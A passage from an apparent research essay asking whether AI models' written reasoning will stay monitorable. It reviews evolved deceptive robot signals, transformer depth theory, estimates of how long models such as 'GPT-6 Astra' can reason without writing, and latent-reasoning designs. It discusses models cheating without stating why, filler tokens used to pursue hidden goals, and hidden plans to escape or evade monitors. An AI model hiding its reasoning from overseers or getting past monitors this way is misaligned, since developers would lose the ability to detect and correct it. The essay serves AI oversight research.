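On this account, whether written reasoning stays honest depends on whether a model would do worse by writing something misleading, not on how much computation the writing takes. The model often would do worse when a task is too long for a single forward pass, because later steps start from the text and a false intermediate result would spoil the answer. On an easy question, misleading text would not hurt its performance. Even on a hard task, only the text that the calculation needs has to be accurate. For example, a model that is cheating has to keep track of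 which file it is editing, but it may not have to write down why it is editing that file.

### Robots with blue lights

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved signalling from scratch in simulation, and the evolved controllers behaved the same way in real robots. Ten robots at a time moved around an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every moment it spent at the food and lost one for every moment at the poison. Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

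A small neural network with 30 weights steered each robot, and an artificial genome, random at first, set those weights. The researchers varied whether the ten robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the parents of the next generation came from the best fifth of individual robots or the best fifth of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations each time.

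In three of the combinations, colonies did better with the lights than without them. Unrelated robots selected as individuals instead evolved misleading signals. They shone their lights far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs other robots still tended to approach the lights. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Reliable signalling therefore evolved only when the robots shared their genes or when selection rewarded the whole colony.

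When the robots were identical and selected by colony, they settled on one of two codes. In 12 runs they lit up near the food and approached blue light, and in eight they lit up near the poison and mostly avoided blue light. The food code was better, with an average score of 260 against 197, but no colony using the poison code switched to it in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have broken a working system. In the other two combinations where signalling helped, robots using the poison code lit up much less often when they detected poison (18% to 24% of the time, against 82%). Four of those runs did switch, which suggests that a code is easier to abandon when robots rely on it less.

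Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, then looked more closely at unrelated robots selected as individuals. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light near the food and other robots evolved to approach the light. Because the robots hadn't evolved to signal anything, the light was what biologists call a cue, information that an animal gives away by accident.

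The researchers measured the information in the light on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a robot always sees the light in the same direction relative to the food. The information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. Robots that lit up near food attracted competitors and left fewer descendants, so the information fell steeply until about generation 46, then levelled off well above zero for the rest of the 500 generations.

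Selection did not eliminate the robots' habit of lighting up near food, because the habit became less harmful as it became rarer. Lighting up there harms a robot only if other robots come. Once fewer robots did it, blue light became a poorer guide to food, and the robots' attraction to it began to fall after generation 36. A robot that still lit up near food then lost less, so selection against the habit weakened until new mutations restored it about as fast as selection removed it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

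The evidence for this explanation is decent but not overwhelming. It predicts stronger selection against the light when robots are more attracted to it. The correlation was positive but averaged only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 lines. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250, and robots then lit up near food about 8% of the time instead of 12%. The information provided by the lights did not fall, because robots with fewer harmful mutations were better at finding food, and the larger crowd there made up for each robot lighting up less often. Some cues may be impossible to remove. For example, a small rodent can't cross the forest floor silently at night, even if natural selection can make it avoid the noisiest ground.

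A model's written reasoning resembles the robots' early blue light. The reasoning spread because it helped models get answers right, and overseers found they could learn from it. If a developer penalises a model for what its reasoning reveals, this creates the same conflict of interest that made the robots go dark. Korbak cites work by Bowen Baker at OpenAI suggesting that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when a developer uses a chain-of-thought monitor as a source of reward.

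The robots' light was no use to the robot that emitted it, whereas a model needs some of its text, which is a reason to expect less suppression in AI. But the pressure on the robots eased because they became less attracted to the light as it became a poorer guide to food. An automated monitor would keep reading uninformative text and penalising whatever it still caught, so training might well suppress readable reasoning further than evolution suppressed the light.

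### Five questions for written reasoning

The biological cases suggest five questions about whether written reasoning will last. Four test the premises of the argument that it will be lost, and the other, about entanglement, goes beyond those premises.

1. *How large is its cost?* The answer depends on who is paying. Developers pay for every token in money and delay. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* lists the likely efficiency gain from latent reasoning among the things researchers most need to find out, because it determines how large the monitorability tax would be.
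2. *Is there a substitute?* There may be one for some tasks and not for others, just as a large brain helped guppies in some tests and not in others. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists larger models' lower reliance on written reasoning among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline.
3. *Is there a path to it?* A substitute that a model can approach through small improvements is a much nearer threat than one that, like the fatherless mice, needs several changes at once.
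4. *Is it entangled with performance?* If a model needs its text to get the right answer, training will tend to preserve the text. The snakes show how little this might guarantee. Tokens could survive as working memory after they had stopped being readable English.
5. *Does anyone reward it?* The robots signalled reliably when sender and receiver succeeded together. Rewarding informative text as well as right answers would be closer to selecting whole colonies.

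### Gradient descent is not a population

Natural selection works on many variants at once and favours those that leave more descendants. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a model, adjusts a single network by moving each weight slightly in the direction that would increase the reward.

Training has no close equivalent to decay through disuse. A fish's genes keep mutating after they stop mattering, but a weight that no longer affects the reward stays roughly where it was, unless a common setting called weight decay slowly shrinks it toward zero. Decay through disuse was enough to explain the loss of spores in most of the laboratory bacteria, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to written reasoning. Side effects are a better guide, because most weights contribute to many abilities. Training that improves a model's mathematics can also change its prose, much as a gene that improves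 a cavefish's jaw might damage its eyes.

Waste also has different effects in evolution and in AI training. A fish that wastes energy has less for growth and offspring, whether or not anyone is measuring. Under outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model that writes ten thousand unnecessary tokens loses no reward unless it runs out of room or the developer has included a penalty for length. Written reasoning can therefore be very expensive for a developer without the training algorithm pushing the model to write less.

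The speeds don't carry over either. Under natural selection, the log odds of a variant with a small advantage *s* rise by about *s* per generation, however rare the variant is. Suppose a model has two ways of answering, uses the cheaper one with probability *p*, and earns *s* more reward when it does. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a training step raises the log odds of the cheaper way in proportion to

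*s* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When the model uses both ways of answering equally often, *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25. When it uses the more efficient one 1% of the time, the product is 0.0099, so the push toward it is about 25 times weaker. Practical methods rescale rewards, which changes these numbers, but they can't reward a way of answering that the model never tries. So whether there is a path to the more efficient way matters even more for gradient descent than for evolution.

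The signalling results probably transfer best to AI. The inequality for honest displays doesn't involve genes, and it applies to any process that favours whatever benefits the sender. The robots even used neural networks, although the researchers evolved the networks instead of training them by gradient descent.

### Developers can see ahead

Researchers produced the fatherless mice by planning ahead and combining changes that were not enough on their own. AI developers can also persist with a design that performs badly at first, so the lack of a gradual path only weakly protects readable reasoning.

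Foresight also lets developers reject a more efficient design because of what they would lose with it, which evolution cannot do. But competition might prevent them from rejecting it, and they would have to notice the loss in time. Outsiders can't easily check whether developers are looking for such a loss. Davies and Bearman proposed that developers publish four indicators of monitorability, two on the quality of the reasoning and two on how well monitors work. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four.

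Dollo's law mostly doesn't apply to AI. A lineage that has lost a complex trait has no stored copy of the genes that built it, whereas a developer can keep the weights of last year's model and run them again. But returning to the old model would mean giving up whatever the newer one does better.

### Text inherited from human writing

Cavefish inherited their eyes from ancestors that needed to see. Similarly, models learned English by imitating text that people wrote for others to read, so their English was legible before anyone trained them to reason in it. This resembles relaxed selection, in that one process produced the trait and a different process now determines whether it lasts.

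But a cavefish inherits its parents' damaged genes, while developers can pretrain each new model from scratch on human writing. Drift in one model's language need not carry over to the next, and a habit that would wear away over many generations might survive a single training run. This protection weakens if developers train new models on the reasoning of old ones.

Inheritance also doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays readable within a single run. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, all trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was noticeably more legible.

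Some commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, took Claude's clear English as evidence that models don't drift far from human language by default. Another argued that Anthropic had plainly put optimization pressure on the reasoning. If that is right, Claude's readable text resembles the brains of the large-brained guppies, which grew because people bred for them, more than it resembles an inherited eye.

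## How much models can do without writing their reasoning down

If a model could do its hardest tasks equally well without writing out its reasoning, developers would have little reason to keep paying for the text. The nearest substitute is the forward pass, in which every model already computes its next token without showing any steps. Theorists have proved limits on what a single pass can compute, but those limits still allow a lot in practice, so researchers have also measured how much real models can do within them.

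### What the extra tokens add

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a problem like finding the final order of five cups after a series of shuffles. A person would apply the shuffles one at a time and note the order after each. Models that had to answer immediately mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five options. Models that wrote down the order after every shuffle did well.

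Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which could have explained the difference. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders without reading them back in. Those models didn't solve the problem either, so the written steps helped because the model could start each one from the written result of the last.

The theory behind the experiment uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, provided it writes about *T* tokens first. The proof orders the gates so that each comes after the gates it depends on, and the model writes one token per gate. On each pass, the model looks up the two earlier values the next gate needs, combines them and writes the result,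 which the bottom layer can read on the following pass. Each pass therefore computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is.

Without those tokens, the same transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones if it rounds its numbers to a fixed precision, as real hardware does. Theorists often let the precision grow slowly with the length of the input, which puts the limit at a larger class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems if they also have gates that take a majority vote.

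What a transformer can compute also depends on how many tokens it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds clear new abilities if it grows in proportion to the input's length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between writing ten tokens and writing a thousand. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey results like these in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. With enough tokens, an idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists believe this class of problems is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

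A bigger gap lies between the theorems and practical tasks, because the theorems fix the number of layers and let the input grow without limit, while real inputs are finite and real models have many layers. With the cups, two shuffles in a row amount to a single combined shuffle, so a network can combine 1,024 shuffles into 512, then 256, and reach the answer in ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 100-layer model would have room for 50 rounds, enough for about a million billion shuffles. The theorem rules out a fixed-depth model that works for every length, but not one that works for every length it would be given in practice.

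Training may not find such a shortcut, and it didn't in Li and colleagues' small models. Other tasks may have no shortcut. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. The theorems also concern tokens in general, so they give a reason to expect that models will keep writing something, but not that it will be English.

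### Counting the steps between words

A more practical approach is to calculate how long a chain of steps a particular model can run before it has to write something. If we simplify by counting each layer as one step, a standard model with 100 layers can run about 100 steps before it has to write a token. If a developer makes the model run half of its layers four times before each token, the limit rises to 50 + 4 × 50 = 250 steps, although the model has no more weights. But a model that loops its layers isn't always deeper than a standard one. For example, a model that runs 60 layers twice is no deeper than a standard model with 120 layers.

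Layers are a poor unit of depth because model designs differ in what they put into one layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuits instead. They treat everything a model computes, including all the passes that produce its text, as one large circuit whose gates take at most two numbers each. They mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens. For each marked point, they consider the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes it from the other marked points. Opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths.

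The phrase "of reasonable size" excludes a giant table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but impossibly large. The two-number rule means operations that can run in parallel add little depth. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, so a model 27 times as large has a bound only 2.6 times as high. Changing the architecture can increase depth far more. If a model passes its internal vectors, instead of tokens, from one reasoning step to the next, its depth is multiplied by the number of steps. If it can also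 store these vectors in a lasting memory and build on them later, its depth has no fixed limit.

The definition leaves open which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, propose a standard that a developer can apply before training begins. A point counts if it meets three conditions:

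- The model learned to produce outputs there by imitating material that people can understand.
- Nobody has since added outputs with no such meaning, such as continuous vectors or invented symbols.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as some other kind of data.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and an input of *S* tokens, the resulting depth is approximately

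*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A 100-layer model with vectors of length 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the vectors raises this to only 9,000, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Looping half the layers four times would raise it to 21,500, more than any open model that reasons in text. Sheffield and colleagues put all of those below 17,000, and found that depth had grown slowly over recent years.

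This standard deliberately ignores changes to the language a model reasons in. If reinforcement learning turns the reasoning into gibberish, the depth stays the same, because the tokens still derive from human text. The measure therefore gives a limit on what can happen between tokens, but a low depth doesn't help a reader who can't understand the tokens themselves.

It also depends on facts that developers may not disclose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues consider this compatible with Astra being two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. Models also store some of each token's internal vectors for later tokens to use. MBaert (2026) argues in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* that in some looped designs, the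 early loops of one token can read what the late loops of the previous token stored, so a hidden chain of reasoning can continue from token to token. A small number of loops per token would then not limit the chain's total length. It isn't known whether Astra works this way, and a commenter on the post pointed out that other statements from OpenAI suggest it doesn't.

### Timing models against people

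A model's depth limits how much reasoning it could do unseen, but the model may use only a small part of that capacity. In *Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured what models actually achieve. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-related topics such as scheming. They used prompts and strict answer formats to stop the models from reasoning in text before answering.

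The researchers rated each question by how long a person would take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. They had real timings for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human timings and asked it to estimate the time. As a second measure of difficulty, they had OpenAI's o3-mini attempt each question eight times with written reasoning, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct attempt.

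Next they fitted a curve to each model's results. It assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as questions get longer:

ln(odds of success) = *a* − *b* × ln(human time)

The no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time without writing its reasoning down. For GPT-5.5 it was 3.0 minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The researchers estimated the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and answers. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

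The evidence for the trend is stronger. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days (interval 167 to 691 days). The rate stayed roughly the same when the researchers used only questions with measured human times, left out any single model, or looked at one subject at a time. The token-based measure doubled every 437 days. If the trend had continued, the horizon would have reached about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

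Models have improved faster when they can write their reasoning down. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier estimate that the length of software tasks models can complete with written reasoning doubles every 182 days. At those rates, task length grows 16-fold in two years with written reasoning and about fourfold without it. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different kinds of tasks, but it suggests that the set of tasks models can do without written reasoning was growing, and the set they can do only with it was growing faster.

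Two problems could make the horizon too high. The first is contamination, where a model has already seen a question and its answer in training. It might then instantly give an answer that would take a person twenty minutes to work out, and this would count as twenty minutes of reasoning. The researchers don't publish their own datasets openly, to keep them out of future training data, but they can't protect benchmarks that others have already published. The second problem is that some questions test recall, as the researchers acknowledge. A person may need a long time to reconstruct a fact that a model has memorised.

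Other problems could make the estimated horizon too low. Reasoning models don't normally answer without writing out their reasoning, and better prompts might improve their performance when they do. Ward and colleagues therefore describe the horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down.

### The estimate for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 members of the same team ran Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they concluded that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes and believed it lay between 8 minutes and an hour. They also cited an estimate of 30 minutes, for mathematics only, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. At the earlier rate of doubling, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken about 2.4 years, and to 40 about 3.8 years, but GPT-5.5 was only months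 old.

The team had to make a questionable assumption to get this range. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Scores that high show that a model can do the tasks, but not how long tasks would have to be before it started to fail, and the suite had few long tasks that could help show this. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours.

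That curve was almost flat. Its slope, *b*, was 0.276, so doubling the length of a question reduced the odds of success by only 17%. A small vertical shift in a curve this flat moves the 50% point a long way, so raising the success rate by five percentage points near the middle would double the horizon.

The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The slope doubled to 0.554 and the horizon fell from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes, although Astra had not answered a single extra question. The result depends heavily on how many failures one imagines. In the team's sensitivity analysis, the median over many resamples changed as follows:

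| Imaginary benchmarks, all failed | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, the shortest at 2 hours | 21 minutes | 7.7 to 57 minutes |
| Twenty, the shortest at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6.1 to 28 minutes |

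The assumption almost entirely determines the upper ends of the intervals but barely changes the lower ends. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra is best at.

The team defended the imaginary failures by pointing to short tasks that Astra does badly on. It solved only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles and 31% of the sudokus, so they thought it reasonable to assume it couldn't do some much longer tasks at all. One commenter on the post agreed that such tasks could well exist, but saw no reason to expect complete failure on everything over two hours, and wouldn't have been surprised by a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and if it had one it would probably be "somewhere north of 8 minutes". That seems the safer conclusion, because poor results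 on puzzles don't justify assuming that Astra would fail every task over two hours.

Astra's results are also too uneven for a single number to summarize well. On the 16 benchmarks that gave usable horizons individually, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a typical value of two or three minutes. The direct comparison with GPT-5.5 is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a curve. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. It scored 77% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1%. Some of the gain may come from a different prompt, which the team used to help Astra answer without reasoning, but the ARC-AGI-2 result would be hard to explain that way.

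MBaert found a similar jump on long chains of simple arithmetic that models had to answer immediately. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. On the longest chains, Astra was partly guessing from statistical patterns, so MBaert wrote new versions using operations that leave no such patterns. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, depth is a poor guide to how much a model can compute without writing its reasoning down. Training may teach a model to use its layers better.

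### Filler tokens

Models can also use filler tokens, a sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100 that researchers insert between a question and its answer. The sequence is the same for every question, so it can't contain reasoning about a particular one. But each filler token passes through all the layers and gives the model another set of vectors to compute with.

In a standard transformer, filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because information still moves only upwards through the layers. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. Without them, it is also limited to problems in that class. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise describes filler tokens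 as less powerful than written reasoning but faster, because the model can process them all at once.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models on problems such as multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers inserted counting as filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 11 points on multi-step arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30, but its interface did not let the researchers insert the filler, so selection effects may have inflated that figure. GLM-5 and two Qwen models gained nothing.

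The effect depended on the kind of filler, but it also varied with the prompt. Sequences that hurt the open model Qwen3-235B when the prompt had no examples often helped it when there were ten. The gain doesn't always come from extra computation on the question. In one test on Qwen, the researchers blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information from the text before them, including the question, and the gain remained. Filler may sometimes help just by changing how a model distributes its attention.

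Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler could help models pursue a second goal without leaving a trace in the text. They told the models to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" if the product met a certain condition. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "N/A" for 44.5% of the odd products, up from 33.5%, and was no worse at multiplying. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model could have checked the last digit of each number without multiplying anything. On the two harder conditions, its gains were not significant.

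Filler also helped Astra on competition mathematics. In the team's tests, 500 counting tokens raised its accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, from 77.1%. On one set of questions about scheming, short filler lowered its accuracy by 14 points. The gain in mathematics means that the horizons above, measured without filler, probably understate what a model can do in ordinary use, when its own text can act as filler. It also makes scaffolding, in which the words describe one thing while the model uses the tokens to compute another, more than a theoretical possibility.

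Training didn't easily strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, and it soon settled on particular kinds of filler but gained no lasting advantage from using them. Training it on examples didn't work either. They then tried rewards meant to encourage the model to work on one question while writing out its reasoning about another, but it found other ways to earn the rewards and never learned to do this. These results cover one model and a few rewards, so other training methods might still strengthen the effect. Developers also have a reason to look for such methods, since a model that did more of its work while reading a prompt could be cheaper to run than one that writes its reasoning token by token.

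### What a model could plan in a few minutes

A horizon of 15 minutes is an average over tasks on which people spend much of their time reading, calculating and checking. A model does some of these things almost instantly, so the average doesn't mean that it can think through anything a person could in 15 minutes. Planning may be harder. Astra's horizon was around 20 seconds on the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs in the right order, and about a minute on chess puzzles. But its accuracy on open-ended questions about strategic scheming was 85%, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5, so the short horizons on puzzles offer limited reassurance.

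Astra's horizon also depends on the required success rate. At 80% instead of 50%, it was only 1 to 1.5 minutes. A model with a hidden plan would often need to be right more than half the time, because a single mistake might expose it.

Ward and colleagues judged that three minutes of hidden reasoning could be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They thought it was probably too little for elaborate plans to gain power, but that 25 minutes would allow much more. If the estimate for Astra is right, a model reached roughly 25 minutes in 2026 rather than 2030. Ward and colleagues also stress that they measured what models *could* do unseen, so the tests are not evidence that any model is hiding a plan.

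Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how worrying it was. One argued that even four minutes is plenty of time for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if the developer is competent and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming in the tests. But this commenter doubted both conditions and found the trend extremely worrying.

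The point about repetition is only partly right for a standard transformer. A model can make the same short decision again at every step, such as whether someone is testing it. But four 15-minute thoughts add up to an hour's thought only if each can start from the conclusion of the last. A conclusion that forms in the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the text, so a long plan would have to leave some trace in what the model writes, whether in its reasoning, its answers or the files it edits. That trace might be brief and easy to miss. If a design lets the upper layers pass their results back down directly, the model no longer needs to leave a trace.

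## Whether latent reasoning can replace written reasoning

Researchers have used two main methods to build models that reason in vectors instead of text. Some models feed their final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. Others run the same layers several times before producing each token. Small models of both kinds work, so some substitute for written reasoning already exists. The argument that optimization pressure would remove readable reasoning depends on how well these models do on hard tasks and what they cost to train and run.

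### Feeding the final vector back

Feeding back the final vector began with Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, describe how it works:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts latent reasoning.
2. The top layer's vector for the last position goes straight into the bottom layer as the next input.
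3. This repeats a fixed number of times (six in their experiments).
4. A second marker ends the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Each extra vector adds another full pass of reasoning that never appears in any text.

Coconut starts as a model that writes out its reasoning, and training replaces the written steps with vectors one at a time until no written steps are left. CODI, which followed in 2025, trains one network to solve each problem both in writing and in vectors. Training pushes the network's internal state just before the answer in the vector version toward its state at the same point in the written version. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector, so every vector has its own training target.

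The first results came from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for answering immediately. It needed about 8 passes per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about which category something belongs to, Coconut got 97.0% right and written reasoning got 77.5%. Hao and colleagues concluded that the vectors let the model search several lines of reasoning in parallel.

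Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested how much models rely on latent reasoning by cutting it short. Their Coconut model almost always gave the same ProsQA answers with no latent vectors, so its advantage on those puzzles probably came from its training. On GSM8K the vectors mattered, but the models usually reached their final answer after half to two-thirds of them.

### Running the same layers again

Jonas Geiping and colleagues took the other route, recurrent depth, in 2025. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that in their 3.5-billion-parameter model, two layers process the input, a group of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the token. Each loop starts from the result of the previous loop and the output of the first two layers. With 32 loops, the computation passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

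Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. The model's score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its maths and coding scores kept improving with more. *Parcae* (2026) also found that the gains from adding loops at run time level off predictably. Later looped models are larger in some respects. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens.

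A looped model still picks a token after its last loop, so it can also reason in writing. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that looping and written reasoning together improved a coding model's results by more than the sum of their separate gains. The best setting was a single extra loop. These results suggest that looping is mainly an alternative to adding more layers, whereas Coconut is a direct alternative to written reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra does use loops, as the press has reported, that alone wouldn't be a reason for its written reasoning to disappear.

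### How much a vector can carry

The main theoretical argument for vectors is that they can carry far more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, almost 7,900 times as much. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a standard model has to get around the token limit by using tokens to describe what it has worked out, or by working it out again at every position.

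But the figure of 131,072 bits greatly overstates the benefit. A question of 50 tokens contains at most 830 bits, and Coconut computes its vectors from the question by fixed arithmetic, so they can't contain more information than the question. They can, however, save the results of earlier computation so that later passes don't have to repeat it. That could be very useful, but the size of the vector doesn't measure how useful.

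Later layers must also be able to decode the vector. Wang and colleagues added a little noise to the vectors during training to make the model less sensitive to small errors. If a number lies between −1 and 1 and noise can shift it by 0.02 in either direction, only about 50 values remain clearly distinct, so the number carries less than 6 bits of information instead of 16.

In practice, models seem to need many latent vectors, although one should be plenty by nominal capacity. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, trained a small extra network to produce a set of latent vectors in a single pass, and the main model used these in place of written reasoning. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% over five tests with 64 vectors and 48.4% with 256, but only 46.9% with 512.

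Written reasoning may also have unused capacity. Jiang and colleagues took written solutions to competition maths problems, averaging about 3,500 tokens, and randomly deleted half the tokens. A model that answered after reading the remaining text still got 90.6% right, compared with 92.8% from the full text. This makes it less likely that these models are limited by how much information text can carry. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the problems in half as many tokens, because it had already done the work, and the remaining half probably often included the key results.

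### What a word corrects

Turning a model's final vector into a token loses information, but it also removes small errors. If the vector is slightly off but the model still picks the same token, the next pass starts from the same input as it would have without the error. A model that feeds back the vector itself passes the error on. An error that grows by 5% each pass will be about 130 times as large after 100 passes, while one that shrinks by 5% each pass will almost disappear.

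Training largely determines which of these happens. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on at most one round of feedback, it became unstable over longer runs. When they included two rounds in 3% of the training batches, it stayed stable for as many as 1,000 rounds. So a model can probably do without the correction that words provide, at least for a while. But their model still uses words, because it combines the previous vector with the token it has just picked. They suspect that this fixed token helps keep the model stable.

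Reasoning in words also gives a model the kind of input it was trained on. During pretraining, the bottom layer receives only vectors that stand for tokens, so a developer can't simply start feeding it vectors from the top layer. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, warn that vectors without a clear target can drift away from meaningful computation and make training unstable in larger models. In *When Shallow Wins* (2026), models scored 10 percentage points higher when they reasoned in writing, although the measured depth of their internal reasoning was almost identical. The paper suggests that writing steers the model's existing computation toward the problem. Depth inside a network is hard to measure, so this is only weak evidence that writing doesn't also make the reasoning deeper.

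### Accuracy and speed on school maths

Latent reasoning matched written reasoning on GPT-2 and then fell behind on larger models. Fan and colleagues compared several methods on GSM8K, all trained on the same 385,000 worked solutions, and added a new one called LOTUS. These are the percentages of problems each got right:

| Model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
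|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 58.4 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 71.5 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

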